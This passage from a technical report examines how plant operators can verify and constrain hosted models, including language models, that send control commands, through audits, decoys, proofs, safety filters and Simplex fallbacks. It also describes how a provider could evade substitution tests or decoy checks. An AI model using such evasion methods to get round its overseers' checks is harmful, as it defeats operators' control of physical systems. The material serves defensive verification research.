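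| The developer's own platform | Long | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last case, power never exceeded 0.07, even when the older model gave a quarter of the answers. Both sources offered the same release, so the platform's settings probably explain the difference, but the paper doesn't establish how. With power this low, the test could miss the return of an old, faulty release at a plant.

A test that allows for honest differences can also miss changes the operator cares about. The legitimate configurations include eight-bit and four-bit weights, so the test isn't meant to detect quantisation, and the four-bit services passed nearly every audit with short answers. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The researchers left this provider out of the 26 honest services, but an operator that had approved a particular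 system prompt would want the test to flag such an addition.

The choice of configurations strongly affects the false-alarm rate. When the researchers removed the configurations that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own service 26.9% of the time with short answers. When they recalibrated the equality and rank tests to allow for the same honest differences, both had zero power against 10% substitution with short answers. The recalibrated tests were the researchers' own adaptations of competing methods, but the result suggests that much of the power in earlier studies depended on knowing exactly how an honest provider would run the model.

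### Providers that recognise the test

All these tests assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A dishonest provider could recognize known questions by comparing hashes or looking for similar wording, as Cai and colleagues explain, and answer them with stored replies from the genuine model. The fingerprinting method that exposed many shadow APIs also uses a fixed set of questions, so a provider that learned them could do the same.

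Providers can recognise some tests more easily than others, since few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token, or send the same paragraph ten times in a row. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that treated such prompts specially would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and serious damage to its reputation if customers found out. A provider can also refuse such requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, although not through its own interface.

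The rank test and *API-TAIL* use prompts that resemble normal traffic, which makes them harder to spot. But Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could send a prompt to the genuine model whenever it expected the cheaper one to give a revealing answer.

A provider may not need to recognise the test to evade it. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an eight-bit model into those from the original. When they reduced the eight-bit share to 20%, the equality test's detection rate fell to about 5%. The test was set to raise false alarms 5% of the time, so it did no better than chance.

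A plant can hide test requests well because all its requests have the same format. But the test readings must be believable. If the room jumps from two degrees too warm to fifteen and back within ten minutes, the provider could guess that the middle reading is a test. Replaying real past commands avoids this problem because the auditor chooses which ones to check after the provider has answered.

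### Telling an approved update from a swap

Suppose a plant used to receive −1.4 when x = 2 and now receives −2.0. The provider may have released k = 1.0 after testing and approval, or an employee may have installed it without permission. The commands are the same in both cases, so any test based only on them will raise an alarm equally often, however many requests it makes.

The missing information has to come from an announcement. B3IT detected a change in a service that was supposed to run Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Together AI's public changelog showed that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for that model to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Without the changelog, this would have looked like a secret substitution. A public log of signed releases would give an operator the same information.

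If behaviour changes without an announcement, the operator should ask why, though the cause may be new hardware or software rather than a new model. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that tracking log probabilities can't distinguish these causes. If the provider announces a release and behaviour doesn't change, the old version may still be running, or the test may be too weak to detect the change.

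A change on the announced date doesn't prove that the provider installed the announced version, because it could have switched to a cheaper model instead. After each release, the operator therefore needs a new comparison with the approved weights, which for a closed model means another replay by the auditor. A model that the provider retrains every night, like Luo and colleagues', would set off a sensitive change detector every morning, so its operator would learn more by replaying a few of each day's commands against that day's signed version.

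## Verifying control commands at the plant

Replaying old commands can expose a dishonest provider, but only after the plant has carried those commands out. To refuse a bad command, the plant has to check it within the time step. Control engineers have developed checks fast enough to do this, but only for controllers much simpler than a language model.

### Deadlines, memory and weak hardware

Waiting for a proof is a bigger problem for a plant than for someone reading a chatbot's answer, because the plant ends up acting on an old reading. If checking the room's commands makes each one arrive a step late, the room settles only if k is between 0.2 and 1.0, just as with a slow model. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ into the delayed equation, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t−1), gives z² − 1.2z + k = 0. If k is below 0.2, one solution for z is greater than 1 and the deviation grows. If k is above 0.36, the solutions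 are complex numbers of size √k, so the temperature swings back and forth, and the swings shrink only if k is less than 1.

A slow check makes control worse even when every command is genuine. With k = 1.0, the temperature swings never die out. A room that starts one degree too warm is 1.2 degrees too warm after one step, because no command has arrived yet. Over the next three steps it is 0.44 degrees too warm, 0.67 too cold and 1.25 too cold, and it keeps swinging by about 1.25 degrees each way, with a full swing every 34 minutes on a five-minute cycle. Without the delay, the same controller would reduce the deviation to 0.2 degrees in one step. The provider could stop the swings by lowering k to 0.36, but the deviation would then take eight steps to fall below 0.2 degrees.

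Many controllers also have a memory. A common type adds up past deviations so that it can correct the temperature of a room that stays slightly too warm for hours. Its command depends on this running total as well as on the latest reading. The check has to cover the memory too, because an attacker can change the total between two steps, and the controller will then apply the unaltered formula to a false number.

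The device that drives a valve or motor is often a small computer, which limits how much checking it can do. *NanoZK* (2026) estimates that checking a proof for a small language model with 12 layers would take about six minutes on one processor thread, or 30 seconds on 12 threads.

### Hidden test readings

Stabile and colleagues have the plant mix its real reading with decoys, which are invented readings whose correct answers it stores. Suppose the room is two degrees too warm and k = 1.0. The plant sends the real reading, 2, and a decoy reading, 1, in random order. The answers should be −2.0 for the real reading and −1.0 for the decoy. If the decoy's answer is wrong, the plant also rejects the command for the real reading.

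The plant encrypts both readings so that the cloud cannot recognise the decoy. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the cloud calculate with the readings without decrypting them. The encryption adds randomness, so the same reading looks different each time.

With n decoys, an attacker who wants to change only the real command has to pick the real reading out of n + 1 encrypted ones, and succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1). The plant reshuffles the readings at every step, so the attacker has to guess again each time. With one decoy, the chance of changing ten commands in a row unnoticed is less than one in 1,000. But a single false command gets through half the time, and reducing that to 1% would take 99 decoys.

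The researchers tested the method on a small two-wheeled robot with an 800-megahertz processor. A workstation stood in for the cloud and sent a new command over Wi-Fi every 0.15 seconds. A full cycle took at most 0.063 seconds, including an average of 0.003 seconds for the decoy. If the time grew in proportion to the number of decoys, 99 would take about 0.3 seconds, twice the interval between commands. Thirty seconds into one run, the workstation began returning the same answer for both readings. The robot detected the change at the first altered step and stopped, though it had a 50% chance of missing the change at that step.

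The robot's controller keeps a running total, which the cloud doesn't have to store. The cloud returns the encrypted total with each command, and the robot sends it back with the next reading. Each request is therefore self-contained, and each decoy includes its own total. This is practical for a few numbers but would be awkward for a controller with a large memory.

Stabile and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by knowing the decoys, because the encryption still hides which reading is which. This holds for an attacker who changes one answer, but an attacker could also change the controller's formula and apply it to every reading. The experiment used only two decoys, and some changes to the formula leave both answers correct. For example, the attacker could add

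0.25 × running total + target − 1.25 × position

to the command for one direction of travel. This comes to zero for both decoys and to something else for most real positions, so the robot would drift off its path without any alarm. More varied decoys would close the gap. The robot's formula has six inputs, and seven well-chosen decoys would be enough to fix every weight in it.

### Sine waves for controllers with memory

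Schlor and Allgöwer extend the idea to controllers whose memory stays in the cloud. The cloud keeps a separate memory for each signal it receives and updates them all in parallel. The plant uses sine waves as decoys, because a constant decoy would lead the controller to settle on a constant answer that the cloud could record and repeat.

The method relies on a property of linear controllers, whose commands are weighted sums of their readings and stored values. If the input to a stable linear controller is a sine wave, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency, and only its height and timing change. An input of a·sin(ωt + θ) gives an output of

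h·a·sin(ωt + θ + φ),

where h and φ depend only on the frequency ω and the controller's weights. Once the plant has h and φ, it can calculate the correct answer for any step without running the controller.

For example, a controller that returns minus the average of the current and previous readings has to remember one number. If the test signal repeats 0, 1, 0, −1, the answers repeat 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, which is another sine wave with 71% of the original height. The first answer is 0.5 only if the memory starts at −1, as though the wave had always been running. The plant therefore supplies a starting memory for each wave, because otherwise it would raise an alarm against an honest provider.

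The plant also sends several copies of the real reading and requires the same answer to each. If the cloud changes some copies and leaves others alone, the answers disagree, and if it changes the answer to a sine wave, that answer no longer matches the expected one. To go unnoticed, it has to change all the copies and nothing else. With n_r copies and n_c waves in random order, there are C(n_r + n_c, n_r) ways to choose n_r signals from the total, and only one of them is right. The probability of an undetected change is therefore

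p = 1/C(n_r + n_c, n_r).

For five copies and five waves, C(10, 5) = 252, so the cloud succeeds once in 252 tries. With one copy and nine waves, which also make ten signals, it would succeed once in ten. For a given total, the cloud is always least likely to succeed when the split is even.

Unlike Stabile and colleagues' robot, the plant can't reshuffle at every step, because the memories stay where they are in the cloud and the cloud could keep track of them. The plant can reshuffle only when it supplies fresh memories, which many encrypted controllers need from time to time anyway. A cloud that has to guess three arrangements in a row succeeds with probability 1/252³, or about 6 in 100 million. But a correct guess works until the next reshuffle. If the plant ran on a five-minute cycle and reshuffled once a day, an attacker who guessed correctly could change 288 commands.

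Replaying old answers doesn't work, because the cloud would have to restart the recording at exactly the right point in waves whose frequencies it doesn't know. The plant can also choose frequencies at which the sampled wave never repeats exactly.

The cloud could still replace the whole controller with one that responds correctly at the test frequencies and wrongly at others. All the copies would agree and all the waves would match. Schlor and Allgöwer give no probability for this attack, because it depends on how elaborate the replacement can be. They recommend using several secret frequencies, changing them along with the shuffle, and choosing some near the frequencies that most easily upset the loop. For the room with the delayed commands, that means a wave that repeats about every seven steps, which is the room's own period of oscillation.

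The method adds little computation. With ten signals, the plant encrypts and decrypts ten numbers per step instead of one, and the cloud can process them together. Schlor and Allgöwer have not tested it in an experiment. Some forms of encrypted arithmetic are slightly inexact, so the plant would have to allow small differences, and the researchers leave the choice of tolerance to later work. They also assume that the controller is stable on its own, which strictly excludes the robot's running total because it never fades.

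### Short proofs in flight control

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on hiding test signals from the cloud. *Verifiable Computing in Avionics for Assuring Computer-Integrity without Replication* (Reinhart, Luettig and colleagues, 2023) uses such proofs to check a simplified pitch controller, which tilts an aircraft's nose up or down. European rules require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, but a complex flight computer breaks down roughly once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Manufacturers therefore install several computers and compare their results. The researchers wanted the same assurance from one computer that proves its results are correct.

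Each cycle of their laboratory system has four steps:

1. A module next to the pilot's stick reads its position, adds a counter and signs both.
2. The flight computer checks the signature and the counter, calculates the new position of the elevator (the movable surface on the tail), and updates its memory.
3. The computer sends the command, a hash of its new memory, and a proof that it followed the formula, used a correctly signed reading and started from the memory whose hash it sent last time.
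4. The module at the elevator checks the proof against the old hash, moves the elevator and stores the new hash. If the proof fails, it holds the elevator where it is.

The elevator module does not need access to the stick position or the memory. The signature rules out invented readings, the counter rules out old ones, and the hash rules out a memory that changed between steps. A broken sensor could still sign a wrong reading, so the proof can also include a comparison of two sensors.

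The system ran ten times per second on desktop processors, limited mainly by the time needed to produce the proofs. It caught the faults the researchers introduced on purpose and exposed an overflow error they had made by accident. The controller was a single smoothing formula that stored one number.

The researchers designed the system to catch random faults. To speed up the proofs, they added elliptic curves smaller than those used for security. They calculate that, with the smallest curve, a faulty computer would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of forging a proof within one second, even if the fault somehow made it run a standard attack. A dishonest provider has much longer, and the researchers' figures imply that the same attack on the same processor core would have about an even chance of succeeding within five minutes. An operator that distrusts the provider would need a larger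 curve, which would make the proofs slower.

*SNARKs for Control System Safety and Security*, a summary from the University of Stuttgart's Institute of Aircraft Systems, describes a much faster successor from 2025. The earlier system had to prove every step of the signature and hash calculations, but the new one builds both checks into the proof system itself. Compared with a standard proof system, it produces a proof in one eighty-ninth of the time. Checking takes 70% less time for calculations on signed data and 33% less for calculations with a memory. Because the baseline is a standard proof system, the pitch controller could not necessarily run 890 times per second. The researchers tested the method on a quadcopter's flight controller and concluded that it is feasible for simple control systems with moderate timing requirements.

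The institute has since turned to more realistic formulas. ILS Stuttgart's *SNARK Circuit Design for Control Systems* describes proofs for PID controllers, which combine the current deviation, its running total and its rate of change. It also describes proofs for a calculation resembling the normal flight law of the Airbus A320, with fixed gains. Proofs are much faster if engineers write the equations for them by hand, but the engineers may leave out a condition, and a wrong command could then come with a valid proof.

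### Checking limits now and arithmetic later

If a proof takes too long for the time step, the plant can do a quick check before it acts and a full one afterwards. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Approach for Verifying the Computational Integrity of Power Grid Controls* (Chang, Macwan and Murphy, 2022) proposes this for a common type of power grid controller, which calculates each new value with a linear formula and then cuts it off at an upper or lower limit.

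Comparisons like these are awkward in a proof, so the plant does them itself. Suppose the limits are 0 and 100, and call the result of the formula v. The controller returns the final value and a second number,

Δ = a(100 − v) + bv,

where a is 0 if the controller applied the upper limit and 1 otherwise, and b is the same for the lower limit. The plant accepts the result only if the final value lies between 0 and 100 and Δ is at least 100.

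| Result of the formula | What the controller does | Final value | Δ | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Applies no limit, correctly | 60 | 100 | Passes |
| 110 | Applies the upper limit, correctly | 100 | 110 | Passes |
| 110 | Applies no limit, wrongly | 110 | 100 | Fails, because the value is too high |
| 60 | Applies the upper limit, wrongly | 100 | 60 | Fails, because Δ is too low |

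A dishonest controller could pass the check by reporting a false Δ. The later proof catches this because it must show that every final value and every Δ in the record follow from the formula.

The plant acts on each command before it can check the proof. If the room's controller sent one proof an hour, the plant would carry out 12 commands before it could check the first. A command of +2.0 instead of −2.0 would pass the quick check if both were within the limits, and a room that was two degrees too warm would end the step 4.4 degrees too warm. When a command fails the quick check, Chang and colleagues have the controller repeat the calculation until the result passes, so an attacker could delay the plant indefinitely by sending bad values. A real plant would need a deadline after which its fallback took over.

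The evidence for this method is thin. Chang and colleagues worked through one example with two values and 29 steps, using whole numbers from 0 to 330. The controller in the example was honest, and its record passed. They didn't test a dishonest controller or measure how long the proof took.

### What the plant must store

A provider can update the model without changing the plant only if the plant's check still works afterwards, which depends on what the plant has stored. Another method, from Cheon and colleagues, adapts Freivalds' matrix check to linear controllers with a memory. The plant keeps a few secret vectors calculated from the controller's weights. The cloud calculates part of the check on disguised versions of these vectors, so it doesn't have to send the controller's memory to the plant.

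| Method | What the plant stores about the controller | What a change of weights requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys (Stabile and colleagues) | Decoy readings with their correct answers | New answers |
| Sine waves (Schlor and Allgöwer) | The height and timing of each expected answer, and the starting memories | New values for all of these |
| Secret vectors (Cheon and colleagues) | Vectors calculated from the weights | New vectors |
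| Flight-control proof (Reinhart and colleagues) | A verifying key made from the formula, and the hash of the last memory | A new key and a new starting hash |
| Split check (Chang and colleagues) | The limits, for the quick check; the formula's weights, for the later one | Nothing for the quick check; new weights for the later one |

Suppose the provider raises k from 1.0 to 1.1. The correct answer to a decoy reading of 1 is now −1.1, and a plant that still checks for −1.0 will reject correct commands. With any of the first four methods, the provider therefore can't update the model until someone changes the stored values. The plant could accept new values remotely in a signed manifest, but its check would then depend on whoever prepared them.

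An independent tester with access to the approved weights should choose the sine waves, calculate the decoys' answers, and send both to the plant in encrypted form. If the provider did this instead, it would know which frequencies to handle correctly, and it could calculate the answers from a cheaper model, which would then pass every test.

Flight-control proofs are easier to update because the verifying key isn't secret. The formula in Reinhart and colleagues' system contains the weights as constants, so each new version of the model needs a new key. Committing to the weights separately would avoid this, but the plant would still need an approved hash of the new version's starting memory at each update. The new version may store different numbers from the old one, and its first proof will fail without that hash.

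With the split check, the provider can change the weights without touching the equipment on site, and an auditor elsewhere can do the later check. However, the on-site equipment can't distinguish an approved version from any other version whose commands stay within the limits. The auditor needs a record of which version was in use at each step. Without it, a legitimate update in the middle of the day would look like a fault.

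### Neural networks in fast loops

The controllers in these studies have few weights, and most are linear. Schlor and Allgöwer's method doesn't apply to neural networks, which don't turn one sine wave into another in a predictable way, and Cheon and colleagues' check also needs a linear controller. Decoys could work in principle if the cloud could run the network on encrypted readings. But a few stored answers are a weak check on a network with millions of weights, because an attacker could train it to give those answers and behave differently on other readings.

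Cryptographic proofs exist for neural networks, but they are far too slow for a fast control loop. In two robot tasks timed in *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), the network took 28 milliseconds per prediction in a loop with a 33-millisecond step and 38 milliseconds in a loop with a 50-millisecond step, leaving 5 and 12 milliseconds for a proof. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a recent system takes 2.2 seconds to prove one run of VGG-16, an old image-recognition network. That is more than 400 times the 5 milliseconds available. The robot's network plans 16 or 24 steps at a time, so proving whole plans would allow between half a second and 1.2 seconds for each, which is still less than the 2.2 seconds needed.

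Adding processors speeds up proving only up to a point. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that the proving time of zkGPT, a system for language models, stopped falling beyond 16 threads on a machine with 192 cores. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists cutting proving time by several orders of magnitude for real-time use as an open research question. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference, even for slower uses. The much faster prototypes FlashProve and Sable appeared two months later.

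Engineers can get faster proofs by proving only that a model's output meets a rule, rather than proving the model's whole computation. In *Hermes' Seal*, Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets a self-driving car prove that the information it shares about its surroundings meets a published rule, such as a minimum level of confidence. In one of their case studies, a graphics processor produced a proof in 8 milliseconds and checked it in 1 millisecond. They consider a proof of the whole neural network computationally prohibitive. A plant could use the same approach to confirm that a command obeys a rule, but it wouldn't learn which model had produced the command.

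For now, a plant that needs both a neural network and a fast control loop would do better to run them separately. A simple controller on site can act many times per second, while the remote network changes the controller's target every few minutes. Sable's proofs would be fast enough for that slower cycle.

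## Safety limits that hold whichever model is connected

The checks so far concern the model or its calculation. A plant can also limit what any command can do, whichever model sent it. The local controls in Google's data centres did a basic version of this by comparing each command with their own constraints. Control engineers have more exact methods, which can keep a plant inside a chosen region even if the remote model is faulty, replaced or hostile. The provider can then update the model without anyone storing a new value on site.

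### A trusted controller beside an untrusted one

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, proposed Simplex so that factories could replace control software while it was running. They describe a line manager who refused a change that would have improved yield and quality, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production. Running the software on several computers that vote on each command didn't solve the problem. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted them, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new software brought down the system. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi call this the "vendor-driven upgrade problem" in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, because commercial components keep costs down but arrive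 with new bugs.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of the design. A high-performance controller runs the plant most of the time and may be too complex to verify. A high-assurance controller is less efficient but keeps the plant stable and safe. A decision module monitors the plant and the proposed commands, and switches between the two controllers. In a plant that uses a hosted model, that model is the high-performance controller, while the high-assurance controller and the decision module stay on site.

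In a demonstration by Sha and colleagues, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Simplex also introduces upgrades in stages. The new component first receives live data and calculates commands, which the system records but doesn't use. It takes over only after its outputs have settled. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process for making semiconductors.

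The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the plant is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it within its limits indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls such a state recoverable. Suppose the room must stay within 10 degrees of its target, so |x| ≤ 10, and the equipment can change its temperature by at most 3 degrees per step, so |u| ≤ 3. The fallback uses k = 1.0, cut off at 3. When x = 9 and an updated model sends +1, the decision module calculates that the next x would be 1.2 × 9 + 1 = 11.8, which is over the limit, and gives control to the fallback. The fallback cools at full power, and the room is 7.8, 6.4 and 4.6 degrees too warm over the next three steps.

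A simpler rule uses only the temperature and leaves a margin for the worst command. Full heating takes a room from 5.8 degrees to 10 in one step, so this rule would switch to the fallback at 5.8, even if the model was cooling the room correctly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that every switching rule depends on how well engineers estimate the recoverable region. If their estimate is too small, the fallback takes over needlessly, and the operator loses much of the benefit of the better model.

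The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If it returned control as soon as the model's command passed the test, a model that always sent +1 would regain control for a step, lose it, and regain it a few steps later. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such rapid switching can wear out equipment. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the plant meets a stricter condition, such as the room being within two degrees of its target, or until a person has looked into the problem.

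None of this helps if an attacker can change the decision module. *S3A* (2012) therefore puts the decision module and the safety controller on hardware separate from the main controller, and allows only trusted engineers to update them, never remotely. It cites Stuxnet, the malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers, as a reason to protect a plant even from a trusted controller.

### A filter for the room

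Simplex replaces the whole command, but a safety filter changes it only as much as necessary. In the room, the filter accepts any command that keeps 1.2x + u between −10 and 10. At x = 9, the product 1.2x is 10.8, so the command must be −0.8 or lower. The equipment can't go below −3, so the allowed commands run from −3 to −0.8. If the updated model sends +1, the filter applies −0.8, the nearest allowed value, and the room reaches exactly 10.

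The filter also needs a safe command available at the next step. At x = 10, the room would reach 12 without a command, so the filter needs a command of −2 or lower, which the equipment can deliver. The same reasoning applies to a room that is too cold. A room that starts inside the limits therefore stays inside, whatever the model sends. Control engineers call a region with this property forward invariant.

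A plant that is within its limits now may be unable to stay within them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed but can't avoid doing so. The room has a similar point of no return at x = 15, because full cooling lowers its temperature only if 1.2x − 3 is less than x. If the operator had set the limit at 20 degrees, a room 16 degrees too warm would pass it nine steps later even at full cooling.

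Real rooms also have disturbances, such as sunshine or an open door. Suppose these can shift the temperature by up to 0.5 degrees per step in either direction. The filter has to leave that much space:

| Deviation x | Allowed commands without disturbances | Allowed commands with disturbances up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| 7 | −3 to 1.6 | −3 to 1.1 |
| 9 | −3 to −0.8 | −3 to −1.3 |
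| 10 | −3 to −2 | −3 to −2.5 |

A safe command still exists at the edge, so the guarantee holds. It would hold for disturbances of up to 1 degree, at which point the room at x = 10 would need full cooling. If the engineers left out the disturbance, the filter would aim for 10 at most and the room could reach 10.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves a general version of this result, in which disturbances enlarge the guaranteed region rather than eliminating it.

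### Control barrier functions

For plants with many variables, engineers often build filters from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard definition for a plant that changes continuously. At every state, the equipment must be able to deliver at least one command for which

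rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the region, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the plant can't cross it. At each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the model's that satisfies this condition.

For the room, h can be the distance to the nearest limit, 10 − |x|. A version of the rule for discrete time steps lets h shrink by at most a fixed share per step, whereas the filter described above lets h shrink to zero in one step. If the share is a fifth, a room at x = 9 may rise only to 9.2, so the highest allowed command is −1.6 instead of −0.8. A filter that uses this rule intervenes earlier and keeps the room further from its limit.

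The optimisation problem has no solution if the safety condition requires more than the equipment can deliver. If a fault halved the room's cooling power to 1.5, for example, the filter would still require at least 2 at x = 10. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that let engineers check in advance whether this can happen in a linear plant. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that the Simplex fallback also may not work once a physical failure has changed how the plant behaves. With the weaker cooling, even a room at x = 9 would pass 10 within three steps.

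A plant can also stay within its safety limits but never reach its target. If the model keeps sending +1, the filter responds with −2 at every step and the room stays exactly 10 degrees too warm. This can happen with a good model too. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines plants that would settle at their target without a filter but may settle elsewhere or circle endlessly with one. Operators should therefore record how often the filter intervenes. A sudden rise after an update is a reason to return to the old version, even if the plant never left its limits.

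The main advantage for remote updates is that engineers verify the filter only once. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify it again when the main controller changes, and that a more complex controller doesn't make verification harder. The fallback can change too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands.

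The US Air Force already uses a system of this kind to protect its F-16 pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student who lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016 and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the aircraft's wings level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. In a psychological study of the system, one pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A plant operator may also be tempted to switch off a filter that keeps overriding a good model.

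### Interface contracts for fusion plants

A filter deals with bad commands but doesn't determine when a model should be in control. Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev, who work at a fusion company, propose in *Robustness by Design* (2025) to set those conditions in advance through interface contracts. They are concerned with a power plant where losing control of the plasma could cause serious damage. Models trained on past data can be fast and precise in familiar conditions but unpredictable in others. Physics-based models cover a wider range of conditions but leave out effects that nobody has worked out. They argue that a plant needs both kinds of model, with explicit rules about which one to trust.

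The contract has three main parts:

- **Domain of validity:** the range of inputs, or the level of uncertainty, within which the plant may use a model's output. A trained model has no obvious boundary of its own, so engineers must impose one.
- **Handover:** the exact conditions under which control passes to another model and, as a last resort, to simple safeguards.
- **Accountability:** a record of which module was responsible for each action, with its version, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

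The paper's example is a trained model that detects whether a plasma is holding its heat well or poorly, and is precise while its instruments work. If the instruments' signals degrade or the model's confidence falls below the agreed threshold, a physics-based model takes over, using coarser but more reliable measurements. The paper proposes this design but reports no experiment.

For the room, a contract might let the remote model act only when the deviation is below 6 degrees, the outdoor temperature is between −10 and 35, and the reading is less than one step old. The plant should test these conditions itself. Glukhov and colleagues also suggest that models output a confidence estimate, but a substituted model can output a high estimate as easily as a genuine one.

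### Language models that command machines

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026) sorts existing systems by how much of the usual safety guarantee survives. The guarantee is strongest when a language model writes control code that engineers verify before use. It is weaker but still useful when the model adjusts targets or limits every few seconds or minutes while a verified controller runs the fast loop. It is weakest when the model chooses the actions itself. Du and Chan recommend the second arrangement for systems in operation and call a safety filter non-negotiable.

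In the room example, the language model could shift the target by r degrees while an on-site controller applied u = −(x − r). The room would then follow x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + r and settle at 1.25r, so a mistaken shift of 2 degrees would leave it 2.5 degrees off. If the connection failed, the on-site controller would keep regulating the room to the last target, whereas a plant that depends on remote commands would stop receiving them.

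The calculation works because the mistake has a known size. Du and Chan report that nobody can yet put a reliable bound on a language model's errors, partly because a model may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. They also report that almost no studies prove the whole loop stable. The plant can supply the bound by rejecting any shift larger than 2 degrees.

A filter also needs current measurements, because a command can be safe at one moment and dangerous the next. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested this in November 2026 in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. They built 15 pairs of cases from three systems (a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door), with the same command allowed in one case and forbidden in the other. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is allowed if a protective light beam is clear and forbidden if something interrupts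 it. They asked four language models to allow or deny the command in each case, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both cases right.

| Model | Pairs correct from the command alone | With the safety rules added | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

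Without the machine's state, the model received identical text for both cases in a pair, so the few correct pairs came from random variation. Ordinary accuracy did not show this. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied every case and was right in 33 of 50, while Mistral 7B allowed every case and was right in 17. Their scores differed only because more of the cases were unsafe than safe.

General-purpose text filters did no better, since they also lacked the state. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on the state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. A small program that applied the rules to the measurements got all 15 pairs right. This was guaranteed because the same rules had defined the correct answers. The result therefore shows only that the information was sufficient.

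The models in this study are small, the researchers wrote most of the test, and no machine carried out the commands. A stronger model would probably score better when given the plant's current state, but no model can tell two identical inputs apart. Taukoor and colleagues recommend that the plant read its current state from a trusted source and check every applicable rule just before acting. They also cite a spray-coating machine that a language model can adjust with no safety check in between.

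### Does the model still matter?

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claims that enforcing rules outside the model can protect a critical system even from an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst intentions. If that is right, an operator concerned only with safety doesn't need to know which model is connected.

In this design, a small module sits between the AI and the actuators. It checks every command against a set of rules and replaces or rejects any that break them. Authorised people sign the module and the rules on offline machines, and the controller checks both signatures before loading anything. The operating system prevents any other program from reaching the actuators.

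The first of the claim's three premises is that the AI and the critical system run on separate devices, which is true of any hosted model. The second is that attackers use only software and networks. This is easier to accept here than for attestation because the module is in the operator's building instead of the suspected provider's, but it still leaves out dishonest staff and contractors.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that people can write rules which cover all foreseeable dangers. The paper's formal proof first uses the signatures to show that the genuine module is applying the genuine rules. It then assumes that a set of rules exists under which every corrected command is acceptable, and concludes that every command will be acceptable. The proof therefore supports the claim that the rules are enforced, but not that they are adequate, a question Wang and colleagues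 say they leave to others.

They also overstate the strength of cryptography. They write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break it only by trying every possible key, if the usual mathematical assumptions hold. But RSA, one of the signature methods they list, needs very long keys because factoring is much faster than trying every key. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a reminder that the assumptions can also fail.

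In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes across maps with blocked squares. Without the module, it succeeded in 90% of trials on 3-by-3 maps, 70% on 5-by-5 and 10% on 7-by-7. With the module, it succeeded in every trial, because the module rejected each illegal step and let the model retry. This was an easy case because the map showed every blocked square, so the rules were complete, and conditions did not worsen while the model planned. A plant keeps changing while the model retries, so the system would need a deadline and a fallback.

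Even with good rules, the operator has to trust whoever signs them. The operator therefore has to choose again between pinning a file and pinning a signer, but the tradeoff is milder because a building's temperature limits change far less often than a model does.

### Harm within the limits

A filter prevents only harm that engineers can define using variables the plant measures. For example, if the room's limits apply to the average air temperature, a pipe behind an outside wall can freeze while the average stays in range.

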